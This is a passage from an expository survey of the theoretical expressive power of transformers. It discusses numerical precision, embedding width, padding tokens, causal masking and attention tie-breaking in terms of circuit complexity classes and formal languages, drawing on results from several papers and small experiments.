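| Mark: both rows above are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: there is an earlier mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head outputs 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head is wrong at positions 4 and 5, where two earlier tokens satisfy ψ. But its failures limit the number of marks, so the second head never has too many tokens to attend to. Combining the two heads gives the correct answer at every position.

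Li and Cotterell show that the logic covers everything such a transformer can do by again analysing the sums in attention. The softmax denominator is a sum of non-negative numbers, so it never decreases, and an automaton that tracks it never returns to a state it has left. The weighted sum of the values can rise and fall, but it has a bounded number of non-zero terms, and the logic can count up to any fixed number.

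Constant precision also reverses the usual ranking of attention types. Li and Cotterell show that saturated attention then has the same power as softmax attention, because its equal weights round to zero in the same way. Both are weaker than unique hard attention that breaks ties by choosing the rightmost position, because its single weight of 1 never rounds to zero.

### Do trained networks stay within the logic?

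Li and Cotterell trained transformers of this kind, with 5 layers and a width of 64, on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They did 15 runs per language, using five random seeds and three learning rates, and counted a language as recognised if at least one run was 100% accurate. The table gives results for eight of the twelve languages.

| Language | Definable with ◇ | Best run | Mean |
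| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begins with b | Yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| Contains an a | Yes | 100% | 88.8% |
| Contains an a and, later, a b | Yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| Ends in b | No | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Contains an a directly followed by a b | No | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| Consists of repetitions of ab | No | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Has an even number of b's | No | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| Some a's, then equally many b's | No | 83.3% | 53.6% |

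The transformers scored 100% on all five definable languages and at most 90% on each of the other seven. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 100% on all twelve, so the training data were sufficient to learn the tasks.

The results closely match the theory, but a shortage of bits cannot explain the failures. The networks used 32-bit numbers, and Li and Cotterell note that the strings were never long enough for the attention weights to vanish. At these lengths, the theorem does not rule out parameters that would let the network count correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what such networks learn from short strings than about what 32 bits can express. In the published version, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell call their model "a restricted idealization".

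Researchers also disagree about how to interpret experiments on counting. Bhattamishra and colleagues reported in 2020 that transformers can learn a harder relative of the last language in the table, whose strings have equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Merrill and Sabharwal take this as a sign that constant precision is too weak a model of real transformers. Li and Cotterell suggest that the earlier tests may have used strings too short to reveal the failure.

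### From logarithmic to polynomial precision

With O(log N) bits, a single pass can count, and the upper bound rises from AC0 to TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal give a logical version of this bound too. They translate every log-precision transformer into a sentence of first-order logic with an extra quantifier that means "for at least half of the positions". This logic can define the last language in the table as the strings in which at least half the symbols are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a. The translation goes only from transformers to sentences, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that transformers cannot express many of the sentences in this logic.

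Svete and colleagues characterise exactly what transformers can compute when polynomially many blank tokens are added to the input. With softmax or saturated attention, constant precision gives exactly AC0 and logarithmic precision gives exactly TC0, provided that each token's vector has at least about log N bits in total. Increasing precision beyond logarithmic does not add expressive power.

Even without blank tokens, extra precision does not take a single pass beyond TC0. Chiang (2025), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proves this for softmax transformers whose numbers have polynomially many bits. Lookup tables for such numbers would be far too large, so Chiang uses known constant-depth threshold circuits that add or multiply n numbers of polynomial length, or divide one by another. The circuit approximates the exponentials in softmax to p bits of accuracy by summing the first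 O(p) terms of a Taylor series.

Chiang's proof for saturated attention needs no rounding, as long as the weights are fractions and the network has no layer normalisation. The circuit stores each number as a pair of integers, a numerator and a denominator. Putting n fractions over a common denominator can make these integers about n times as long, so after L layers, p-bit numbers can grow to O(p · n^L) bits. This is polynomial in n because L is constant. With log n layers, the estimate would be p · n^(log n), which is not polynomial, so the proof would fail.

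Chiang also proves a version that does not depend on how the transformer rounds. For any constant k, a TC0 circuit can compute a softmax transformer's final output with an error of at most 2^(−n^k). If the transformer always separates "yes" from "no" by more than that, its language is in TC0, even if it uses exact real arithmetic.

Chiang acknowledges that these levels of precision go far beyond what is practical. But the theorems show that short numbers do not cause the TC0 limit. Unless TC0 = NC1, a constant-depth network could not track the five cups even if its numbers were as long as its input, or much longer.

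### Why precision cannot be unlimited

With unlimited precision, two numbers can hold the whole tape of a Turing machine, one for the part to the right of the head and one for the part to the left. Suppose the tape to the right reads 1 0 1 1, and the network stores it as the binary fraction 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. The network can read the first cell by checking whether the number is at least ½. To remove that cell, it doubles the number and subtracts the bit just read, which leaves binary 0.011, or 0.375. To put a new cell at the front, it halves the number and adds ½ for a 1 or nothing for a 0. Moving the head transfers a cell from one number to the other.

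Each step of the machine then takes a few simple operations on two numbers. A network that looped its layers could therefore run any Turing machine inside a single vector, without attention or reasoning tokens. But a tape of a million cells would take a million bits, and a number with O(log N) bits can hold only O(log N) cells.

Chiang's result implies that one pass through a constant number of ordinary layers cannot exploit the trick of packing the entire text into one number. The trick becomes a problem if the layers are looped, or if the feedforward step is more powerful, like the one Merrill and Sabharwal allow in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. If attention could give that step the entire text in one number, the step would have enough memory to solve very hard problems by itself. Weights with infinitely many digits would be worse still, because they could store the answers to the halting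 problem, just as a non-uniform family of circuits can.

Merrill and Sabharwal argue that logarithmic precision captures the fact that in real models no single number can hold a long text. GPT-3, for example, processed up to 2,048 tokens with numbers of 16 or 32 bits, so it had to spread its computation over many positions.

### When to round, and in what order to add

Attention weights may need rounding before they are used in a sum. If three tokens share the highest score, each should get a weight of ⅓, which no binary floating-point format can store exactly, so *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* gives separate error bounds for the weights. Theorists follow two conventions for rounding the sums. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Chiang, add all the terms exactly and round once at the end, while Li and colleagues round after each addition.

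The choice can reverse an answer. Majority on 1,000 bits in bfloat16 can also be computed by giving each 1 a value of +1 and each 0 a value of −1, so that the sign of the average gives the answer. If the head adds exactly and rounds once, 501 ones and 499 zeros average to about 0.002, which has the right sign. This encoding avoids the earlier difficulty because floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 0.5.

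Rounding after each addition gives a different result. The softmax denominator, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, stops growing at 256, so every token gets a weight of 1/256. If all the 1s come first, the running weighted sum reaches 1 after 256 of them and stops growing. The 499 zeros then lower it to about −0.95, which has the wrong sign. With the zeros first, the same bits give about +0.96. Graphics processors usually keep running totals in 32 bits, so such a count stops growing at about 16.8 million instead of 256.

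Li and Cotterell's proof of the exact match with the past-only logic requires attention weights to vanish on long texts, but in the same example no weight falls below 1/256 at any length. The match therefore depends on the rounding rule, and their proof does not carry over unchanged to the rule used in the example.

The TC0 bound is less fragile. Li and colleagues prove that it still holds with rounding after each addition if the numbers are fixed-point, with O(log n) bits and no exponent. They leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, even with a constant number of exponent bits, and what happens when the additions form a tree instead of a chain.

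Fixed-point addition is exact until a total exceeds the largest available number, B, at which point Li and colleagues replace the total with B. The order of operations can therefore change the result. If B = 7, then (7 + 1) − 1 = 6, but 7 + (1 − 1) = 7. Adding B to a number and then subtracting it again changes every positive number to 0 and leaves negative numbers as they were, so a layer built only from additions can compute a non-linear function. Svete and colleagues use non-associative arithmetic for this purpose in their constructions.

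The order of addition can even take the place of position vectors. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) studies networks without masking or position vectors, which in exact arithmetic cannot detect the order of their input. If the network adds from left to right and rounds after each addition, it can recover the order of distinct tokens from the third onwards, but not the order of the first two, because x + y always equals y + x. Park and colleagues also find that these networks can represent all order-independent functions on short inputs but not on long ones, because repeated additions eventually stop changing the sum.

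A construction that exploits such effects holds only for machines that add in the assumed order. The points of a graph have no natural order, so *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) instead assumes that the network always adds numbers from smallest to largest. The total then depends only on how often each number occurs, and copies beyond a fixed cap make no difference.

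## How embedding width trades against precision

Attention can tell tokens apart by several entries of their vectors at once, not just by a single number. A vector with D entries of b bits each can take 2^(bD) different values, so labelling N positions requires

2^(bD) ≥ N, or b · D ≥ log₂ N.

Svete and colleagues call b · D, the number of bits available at each token in each layer, the transformer's volume. A volume is sufficient if it grows at least as fast as log N. A designer can provide it with higher precision or wider embeddings.

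### Two codes for a position

If N = 1,024 and the numbering starts at 0, each position needs ten bits. A single ten-bit entry can hold the label 693 directly, or ten one-bit entries can hold its binary digits, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Both codes have a volume of 10, but attention needs a different method to look up each one.

For the binary code, Li and colleagues write each bit as +1 or −1 and use clamped arithmetic, which keeps every running total between −B and B, where B is the largest available number. Each bit of the label adds two terms to the attention score. The first is +B if the query's bit equals the key's bit and −B if it doesn't. The second is always −B. A matching bit therefore takes the total from 0 up to B and back to 0. A mismatch takes it to −B, and the clamp keeps it there when the second term is added. Any later match raises the total to 0 and then returns it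 to −B. The final score is 0 for an exact match and −B for every other position.

Since e⁰ = 1 and e^(−B) rounds to 0, where B is the largest representable number, softmax puts all its weight on the right token. Three bits are enough for this. With a sign bit, one bit before the binary point and one after it, B is 1.5, and e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 rounds to 0 because the available numbers are multiples of ½.

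A single number is harder to look up, because the product of a query and a key is largest for the largest key, even when another key equals the query. Svete and colleagues therefore use two numbers and place position n, starting from n = 1, at the point (√(1/n), √(1 − 1/n)) on the unit circle. The dot product of two such points is 1 if they are equal and smaller otherwise. It is 0.71 for positions 1 and 2, but for positions 1,023 and 1,024 it is only about 10⁻¹⁰ below 1. The network needs enough precision to detect that gap, and it multiplies the query by N⁵ so that the weights on the wrong positions round to zero. The proof requires 6 log₂ N bits after the binary point, which is 60 for N = 1,024. The counting argument thus gives the right rate of growth, but a working construction can need several times as many bits.

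### A separate network for every length

The two-number code has the same width at every length. The binary code needs ten entries for 1,024 positions and eleven for 2,048, so every weight matrix gains rows and columns as the text grows. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, call logarithmic width "necessary and sufficient" for a fixed-precision model to identify its positions. Their theorems therefore concern a family of transformers, with one network for each N.

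The value of such a theorem depends on how the networks in the family are related. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) requires two Turing machines that use O(log N) memory. One receives N and outputs the weights, and the other receives N and a position and outputs the vector for that position. This logspace-uniform family is a compromise between Li and colleagues' arbitrary families and Merrill and Sabharwal's single network for all lengths.

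London and Kanade defend the compromise by noting that between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta doubled the width of its largest model and raised the context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens. This is weak support, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has the same width as its Llama 2 counterpart but also has a 128,000-token context window. Li and colleagues have a better example in GPT-style models that learn a separate vector for each position and therefore need more parameters for longer texts. They concede that such a model cannot learn the vectors for positions beyond its training length.

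### Position vectors that hold a circuit

Position vectors can store more than a position. In Li and colleagues' chain-of-thought construction, each one also stores the type of a circuit gate and the binary codes of the two positions that hold the gate's inputs. If the vector contains "AND, 2, 3", attention fetches the values at positions 2 and 3, and the feedforward network combines them. Including the position's own code and a few spare entries, each vector needs 36 entries for a circuit of 1,024 inputs and gates. The weights are the same for every circuit of that size, so everything specific to the problem is in the position vectors.

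An arbitrary family of transformers can contain information that no algorithm could supply. For example, its position vectors can describe the circuits for the halting language. Each network in that family is an ordinary transformer, but no program can print all the position vectors. Li and colleagues note that if a Turing machine has to generate the parameters efficiently, polynomially many reasoning tokens give exactly P instead of P/poly.

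Even in a logspace-uniform family, position vectors can supply values that the network would otherwise have to compute. In Svete and colleagues' constructions with constant precision and looped layers, these values are quotients and remainders of position numbers.

### Blank tokens as working space

On a text of N tokens, attention computes about N² scores. A network of logarithmic width and precision therefore corresponds to a circuit with about N² gates, times a power of log N. But AC0 and TC0 allow circuits of any polynomial size, such as N¹⁰, so such a network seems too small to compute everything in either class.

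Padding removes this cap. The designer appends blank tokens, such as dots, which London and Kanade call pause tokens. The number of tokens is polynomial in the input length, and the designer chooses the polynomial to suit the problem. The network processes them all in parallel with the same number of layers, so they add working space without adding sequential steps as a chain of thought does.

London and Kanade give every wire and every gate of a circuit its own pause token, and the position vectors record which is which. Two transformer layers then compute one level of the circuit:

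1. Each wire's token attends to the input or gate that the wire comes from, and copies its value.
2. Each gate's token attends to the tokens of its incoming wires, and the feedforward network computes the gate's output.

Merrill and Sabharwal's network for circuits described in the prompt works in much the same way, except that here the position vectors contain the description.

With logarithmic precision, a gate can average its inputs and compare the result with a threshold, as TC0 requires. With constant precision the average is unreliable, but computing an OR only requires detecting whether any input is 1. A single 1 stays detectable because the softmax denominator is clamped at B, which keeps each wire's weight at 1/B or more. For an AND gate, the network flips the inputs, computes the OR and flips the result.

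Conversely, a circuit of the matching class can simulate the padded transformer, since polynomially many extra tokens make the circuit only polynomially larger. Therefore, with logarithmic width and polynomial padding, constant-precision transformers are exactly as expressive as AC0 circuits, and logarithmic-precision transformers are exactly as expressive as TC0 circuits. Both equivalences hold whether the transformer and circuit families are both arbitrary or both logspace-uniform.

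The AC0 result depends on the clamp. If totals wrapped around instead, the network could still compute everything in AC0, but London and Kanade point out that AC0 circuits could no longer simulate the network, because these circuits cannot do addition that wraps around.

### Which choices change the class

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* extends these equalities to other widths, depths and kinds of attention. Svete and colleagues keep the polynomial padding and the logspace-uniform families. Their numbers have b bits on each side of the binary point, and the network rounds after every operation. In the table, ACᵏ is TCᵏ without the gates that count.

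| Depth | Precision | Constant width | Logarithmic width | Polynomial width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Constant | Too little volume | AC0 | AC0 |
| Constant | Logarithmic or polynomial | TC0 | TC0 | TC0 |
| About (log N)ᵏ loops, k ≥ 1 | Constant | Too little volume | ACᵏ | ACᵏ |
| About (log N)ᵏ loops, k ≥ 1 | Logarithmic or polynomial | TCᵏ | TCᵏ | TCᵏ |

Once the volume is sufficient, width does not change the class. Svete and colleagues prove this for TC0 by checking the two extremes. For the narrow extreme, they replace the binary codes in London and Kanade's network with the two-number code. This shrinks the position vectors to seven entries (three flags and two codes), and the network can still evaluate any TC0 circuit. For the wide extreme, they use the same kind of threshold circuits as Chiang to show that even networks of polynomial width and precision stay within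 TC0. Every combination in between therefore also gives TC0.

Extra precision can replace embedding width, but not the other way round. One ten-bit number can count to 1,023, but ten one-bit entries cannot, because attention sums the entries separately, without carrying between them. A polynomial number of short entries fails for the same reason.

London and Kanade note that the weights can have constant precision, except those used to compare a sum with a threshold, as long as the values computed from the input keep logarithmic precision.

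At constant depth, the gap between the precision levels is the gap between AC⁰ and TC⁰, which is proven. For looped networks, the gap is only conjectured, because a proof that AC¹ ≠ TC¹ would also settle the open question of whether TC⁰ equals P. The gap can't be large, because TCᵏ lies inside ACᵏ⁺¹. A constant-precision network can therefore make up for its lower precision by running about log N times as many loops.

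Softmax and saturated attention give the same classes throughout the table. The main step in proving this is to make softmax imitate saturated attention exactly. Two different scores with b = c log₂ N bits after the binary point differ by at least 2^(−b) = N^(−c). If the temperature shrinks somewhat faster than this, the weight on all the lower scores rounds to zero. But the temperature then depends on N, and Svete and colleagues leave open whether a single softmax network could do the same at every length.

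For saturated attention, Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a single padded network of constant width and logarithmic precision, used at every input length, matches TC0 circuits under a stricter form of uniformity.

These results are for fixed-point numbers, and Svete and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to floating-point arithmetic, especially the upper bounds.

### Does a network need the padding?

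London and Kanade prove that pause tokens strictly increase expressivity for arbitrary families of networks with constant precision and logarithmic width. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate any unpadded network of this kind, and AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits. Their result for logspace-uniform families is weaker because it compares networks with the same fixed number of layers and allows up to 2^((log n)ᶜ) pause tokens for a constant c, which is more than any polynomial.

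For logarithmic precision, London and Kanade leave open whether padding adds power. They explain that the known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are only slightly more than linear in the number of wires, whereas attention already uses about n². For arbitrary families, however, a counting argument by Li and colleagues shows that padding does add power. There are at least 2^(n^(K+1)) different functions with simple AC0 circuits of size about n^(K+1), but only about 2^(n^K · log n) circuits of size n^K, up to constants in the exponent. Some of these functions therefore cannot be computed by any unpadded network of logarithmic width and precision, although padded networks can compute them all.

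A counting argument proves that such functions exist but doesn't provide a simple algorithm for building their circuits, so the uniform case remains open. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded networks also fail to compute some functions in the uniform class, unless circuits of one fixed polynomial size are enough for the whole class.

### Learning parity with pause tokens

Evidence that blank tokens help real language models is mixed. London and Kanade cite Goyal and colleagues, who improved a model's results on question answering and mathematics by training it with up to 50 pause tokens before its answer. They also cite Lanham and colleagues, who found that a model performed worse when dots replaced its chain of thought at test time.

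London and Kanade trained small transformers on PARITY, using two layers, four attention heads and a width of 32. The inputs were random strings of 20 to 300 bits. For each length, they used 500,000 training strings and averaged the test accuracy over three runs. They expected causal masking to be an obstacle because only the last token can attend to the whole input. Pause tokens come after the input, so each of them can attend to all of it.

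No network did better than chance when trained only on the final answer, so London and Kanade added hints, which are extra training targets. The networks with n pause tokens were trained to output whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. For 1 0 1 1 these targets are 1, 1, 1, 0. A second layer can take their alternating sum, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. Networks without a causal mask received the same hints on the input tokens. Causally masked networks without pause tokens couldn't use these hints, because most of their tokens can attend to only part of the string. Their targets were instead the parity of the string up to each token, which for 1 0 1 1 is odd, odd, even, odd.

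The causally masked networks without pause tokens fell to chance by length 100. Those without a mask stayed nearly perfect up to about length 200, and those with pause tokens did even better.

The first group also received different hints, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of pause tokens. Running parities may be harder for a two-layer network to learn than threshold values. The comparison with the unmasked networks is fairer because both groups learned from the same hints. Neither comparison measures expressivity directly. Chiang and Cholak's transformer recognises PARITY without padding, and London and Kanade say they have no theoretical results on what training can find.

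### Why logarithmic width is the usual choice

With a volume of five bits, a network has only 32 labels for 1,024 positions, so at least one label must be shared by 32 or more positions. Causal masking still provides some information about order, because each token attends to a different stretch of the text. For constant volume and no padding, Li and Cotterell's past-only logic describes exactly what a network can compute. Svete and colleagues report that no one knows whether padding or a less uniform family would add expressive power at constant volume. They expect that describing networks with less than logarithmic volume exactly will require classes smaller than AC0.

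Polynomial width has the opposite problem, because it makes most of the transformer unnecessary. Li and colleagues use a separate network for each input length and reach all of AC0 or TC0, depending on the precision, without padding. One attention layer copies the entire input into a single vector, and the feedforward steps then evaluate the circuit there. Svete and colleagues prefer padding because it spreads the computation over many tokens and lets the weights stay the same at every length.

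Polynomial width also makes the weight matrices very large. For a million tokens, a square weight matrix has 400 entries if the width is 20, about the base-2 logarithm of the length, but a trillion if the width equals the length. Logarithmic width is the smallest that lets a constant-precision network identify every position. With logarithmic precision, constant width would be enough to do this. London and Kanade also consider logarithmic width the closest to current practice.

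## Causal masking and the strict variant

A mask determines which positions a token can attend to. Merrill and Sabharwal write both causal masks as one attention sum with a variable upper limit:

aᵢ = Σⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · v(hⱼ),  for j = 1, …, c(i),

where v(hⱼ) is the value vector at position j. The ordinary causal mask sets c(i) = i, and the strict one sets c(i) = i − 1. For a text of four tokens, the table shows which masks let the token in each row attend to the token in each column.

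| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 2 | Both | Ordinary only | Neither | Neither |
| 3 | Both | Both | Ordinary only | Neither |
| 4 | Both | Both | Both | Ordinary only |

The masks differ only on the diagonal. Under the strict mask, the first token has nothing to attend to, so its attention output is the zero vector by convention. Each token keeps its own information because each layer adds the attention output to the token's existing vector.

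### What a proof gains from causality

Under either mask, a new token leaves every earlier vector unchanged. This lets a theorist prove a construction correct one token at a time, by assuming that the first i tokens hold the right values and checking only token i + 1. Without a mask, the new token would enter every average, and the proof would have to start again. (The same property also saves time when a Turing machine simulates a transformer.)

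Causal masking also provides information about order. If a network has neither a mask nor position vectors, rearranging the text only rearranges the output vectors, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. Adding position vectors doesn't always fix this. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) consider networks with unique hard attention and a finite set of position vectors. In a long enough text, two positions must share a vector, so an unmasked network can't detect a swap of the letters at those positions. It therefore can't check that all a's come before all b's, which a masked network can do without any position vectors.

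A causally masked network can compute a token's position. Suppose the text begins with a marker, $, at position 0, and one head attends equally to every position the mask allows. The value is 1 at $ and 0 elsewhere. Under the strict mask, the head averages over i positions at token i and outputs 1/i. In the text $ b a b, the outputs at the three letters are 1, ½ and ⅓. Under the ordinary mask they are ½, ⅓ and ¼, which identify the positions equally well.

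Merrill and Sabharwal note that the marker is unnecessary if the first token can be recognised in some other way. The strict mask makes this possible because a head whose values are all 1 outputs 0 at the first token, which has nothing to attend to, and 1 at all the others. The same head outputs 1 everywhere under the ordinary mask.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a decoder without position vectors can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can then use the distance between two tokens in their attention scores. But the fractions that encode neighbouring positions get closer together as the text grows, and those for positions 998 and 999 differ by only about one millionth. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that telling such neighbours apart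 requires ever larger parameters, so this encoding is weaker than explicit position vectors.

Trained networks make some use of the mask, though perhaps not in this way. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that causal language models without position vectors were competitive with standard ones, and that their internal vectors contained information about absolute position. They conjecture that the models estimate how many tokens precede each one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports a more limited ability. Causally masked networks without position vectors could learn to favour the beginning of a sequence but not the end. A full numbering of positions would have allowed them to favour the end too. Both findings concern what networks learn in training, so neither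 contradicts the construction of 1/i.

A causal mask prevents each token from using what comes after it. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a causally masked network can overcome this restriction by using blocks of blank tokens to simulate an unmasked network, with the amount of padding proportional to the depth. In each layer, every block attends to the block before it, which holds the previous layer's results for the whole text.

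### The self-match problem

Many algorithms have to find the latest earlier position with the same label as the current token. Suppose six tokens have the labels A B A C B A. For the last token, that position is 3.

Saturated attention would average over all matching positions, so Merrill and Sabharwal add to each score a small bonus that grows with position. The bonus is too small to make up for a mismatch, but it breaks ties between matches. Under the strict mask, the last token's search finds matches at positions 1 and 3 and returns 3. Under the ordinary mask, position 6 also matches and has the largest bonus. Every token's search then returns the token itself, which provides no new information.

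Merrill and Sabharwal need this search to read the tape of a simulated Turing machine. It requires a strict mask, which they call "slightly nonstandard". Their construction for finite automata works with either mask, because each token it generates looks up an input symbol at a different, known position.

A plain average is easy to correct. On the text $ 1 0 1 1, suppose a head with the ordinary mask averages the bits and counts $ as 0. The last token gets 3/5. Its own contribution is its bit times 1/5, and the head that averages the marker supplies the 1/5. A feedforward network can compute this product as

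max(0, 1/5 + bit − 1),

which is 1/5 if the bit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. Subtracting it leaves 2/5, which is the sum of the earlier bits divided by 5. The strict mask would have divided by 4, but all the token's averages now have the same denominator, so comparisons between them are unaffected.

Subtraction cannot correct a lookup. If all the weight is on the token itself, removing its share leaves zero, with no trace of the earlier match. An extra layer can solve the problem, however, by having every token first copy the vector of the token directly before it:

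| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | A | B | A | C | B | A |
| Label copied from the previous position | None | A | B | A | C | B |

The last token then searches the copies instead of the originals. The latest copied A is at position 4 and came from position 3, the right answer. Token i can search all the copies up to its own position, and these describe exactly the tokens before it.

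The copying layer must find position i − 1. With a start marker and logarithmic precision, the token at position i can compute i − 1 and search for an exact match, which is never the token itself. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their Turing machine construction requires the strict mask, but given this argument, the mask seems mainly to save a layer.

### Repeated letters under unique hard attention

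Without position vectors, the choice of mask can change which languages a network recognises. Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that networks with unique hard attention and strict masking recognise exactly the star-free languages. With ordinary masking, they recognise exactly those star-free languages in which repeating a letter never changes whether a string is in the language.

A language is star-free if one can build it from single letters by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The language (ab)*, which consists of repetitions of ab, is star-free despite the star in its notation. Apart from the empty string, it contains exactly the strings of a's and b's that begin with a, end in b and never have the same letter twice in a row. The language (aa)*, which consists of strings of an even number of a's, is not star-free. The lecture notes *Transformers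 with unique-hard attention* (2024) explain the difference by noting that an automaton for a star-free language can check whether something happened but cannot count in a cycle such as odd, even, odd, even.

To show that the networks can recognise every star-free language, the proof uses a temporal logic with the operator "since". The formula "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. One head with rightmost tie-breaking can check this:

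1. It attends to the latest earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false.
2. It returns whether ψ is true there.

To evaluate "b since #" at the last token of # b b a, the head attends to the # and returns true. At the last token of # b a b, it attends to the a and returns false. This logic defines all the star-free languages, so networks that can evaluate its formulas can recognise all of these languages.

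Conversely, the logic can describe any such network because the network can produce only finitely many vectors. In each layer, a token's new vector depends only on its old one and the one it retrieves. With two letters, there are at most 2² = 4 vectors after one layer, 16 after two and 256 after three, whatever the length of the text. A formula can list them all, so even unlimited precision gives these networks no extra power.

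With the ordinary mask, a transformer cannot detect repeated letters. Suppose a text contains two a's in a row, which start with the same vector. The second a can attend to everything the first can, and also to itself, but its own vector is the same as the first a's and so adds no new option. Both a's therefore retrieve the same vector and are still identical after the layer. Later tokens also retrieve the same vector whether the text has one a or two. The same argument applies to each later layer, so extra depth doesn't help.

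Yang and colleagues call the remaining languages stutter-invariant. One example is (a⁺b⁺)*, which allows each letter in a string of (ab)* to be repeated any number of times. The language (ab)* is not stutter-invariant, because doubling a letter in one of its strings gives a string outside the language.

Detecting "aa" in a short text shows the difference. In the first layer, all scores are equal, so the rightmost rule selects the last position the mask allows.

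| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | b | a | a | b |
| Retrieved under the strict mask | None | b | a | a |
| Mark: the token and the retrieved token are both a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrieved under the ordinary mask | b | a | a | b |

Under the strict mask, a second layer checks for an earlier mark. The last token detects the mark at position 3, and the network accepts. It also accepts if the last token itself has a mark. Under the ordinary mask, every token retrieves its own letter. No choice of weights makes such a network accept b a a b and reject b a b.

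Longer patterns may require more layers. Yang and colleagues consider the language of strings that contain k a's in a row once all the c's are deleted. For k = 2, this language includes abaca, because deleting the c gives abaa. A strictly masked network with k layers can recognise this language, but no such network with k − 1 layers can. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

### Breaking ties to the left or to the right

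The method for detecting "aa" also depends on the rightmost rule. With equal scores, the leftmost rule would make every token retrieve the first one. Changing the search condition doesn't help, because under the leftmost rule token i can retrieve position i − 1 only if no position before i − 1 meets the condition. But position i − 2 had to meet the same condition for token i − 1 to retrieve it, and token i can also attend to position i − 2.

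*Unique Hard Attention* proves that strictly masked networks with the leftmost rule recognise exactly the languages of Li and Cotterell's past-only logic, a smaller class than the star-free languages. The rightmost rule can simulate the leftmost one in two steps. Suppose positions 2, 4 and 5 match a search. The network first flags every position that has a match before it, which includes 4 and 5 but not 2. It then searches for a match without a flag and finds position 2. This also relies on the strict mask, because the ordinary mask would let position 2 attend to itself, and the network would flag it too.

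Because the past-only logic also describes Li and Cotterell's softmax networks, *Unique Hard Attention* suggests that the leftmost rule is the better model of real attention. This might explain why transformers struggle to recall the most recently written value in a sequence of "write" and "read" instructions, and why position encodings that favour recent tokens work well. The paper gives no direct experimental support for either explanation.

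Whether softmax networks match the past-only logic depends on their arithmetic. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) studies softmax networks that add floating-point numbers from left to right. A token's contribution can be too small to change the softmax denominator but still change the weighted sum of the values. This gives the network a kind of memory that the past-only logic lacks. Such networks recognise only star-free languages, and they can recognise all of them if the designer may connect the layers freely. Networks with a modified softmax that lacks this effect recognise only languages in the past-only class.

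### Decoders that attend to themselves

Deployed decoders generally use the ordinary mask. What they lose by it depends on their other features.

With position vectors, networks with the ordinary mask may lose only some depth. A code that only marks positions as odd or even is enough for unique hard attention with the rightmost rule, because each token can attend to the latest position with the opposite code, which is always the one directly before it. The copying layer then works as before, so two layers with the ordinary mask can simulate one strict layer. Position vectors can also add power that strict masking alone lacks. Yang and colleagues show that with sine and cosine position vectors of rational frequency, strictly masked networks recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, which include (aa)*.

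For softmax attention with fixed precision and no position vectors, Li and Cotterell argue that the ordinary mask is strictly weaker. Their example is the language of strings that begin with bb. Under the ordinary mask, the first two b's have identical vectors in every layer, because an average of identical vectors doesn't depend on how many there are.

This argument is convincing for a language model that predicts the next token from the latest vector, since only another b may follow the first b, while anything may follow the second. It is less conclusive for a network that answers at the end of the text. In b a, attention at the a can average over one b and one a, whereas in b b a it can average over two b's and one a. The vector at a later token can therefore reflect the number of b's, even though the vectors at the b's cannot.

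Li and Cotterell also trained networks on this language. With the strict mask, the best run was 100% accurate and the mean was 96.3%, compared with 95.8% and 74.4% with the ordinary mask. The strict mask made the task easier to learn, but the experiment cannot rule out that some weights would work with the ordinary one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) gives an exact logical description for each mask, with a slightly different logic for the ordinary one, so it does not have to choose between them.

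A start marker removes much of the difficulty for softmax. Yang and colleagues discuss the language of correctly matched brackets nested at most two deep. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers without a marker failed to learn this language. They attributed this to the opening brackets at the start of a text all getting the same vector. With a marker, the first bracket can give the marker a weight of ½ and the second a weight of ⅓, so their vectors differ. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed that adding a marker overcame the limitation in trained networks. At fixed precision, these weights become indistinguishable on long runs of brackets, but logarithmic precision keeps them distinct at every length.

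## How a transformer simulates a Turing machine, one token per step

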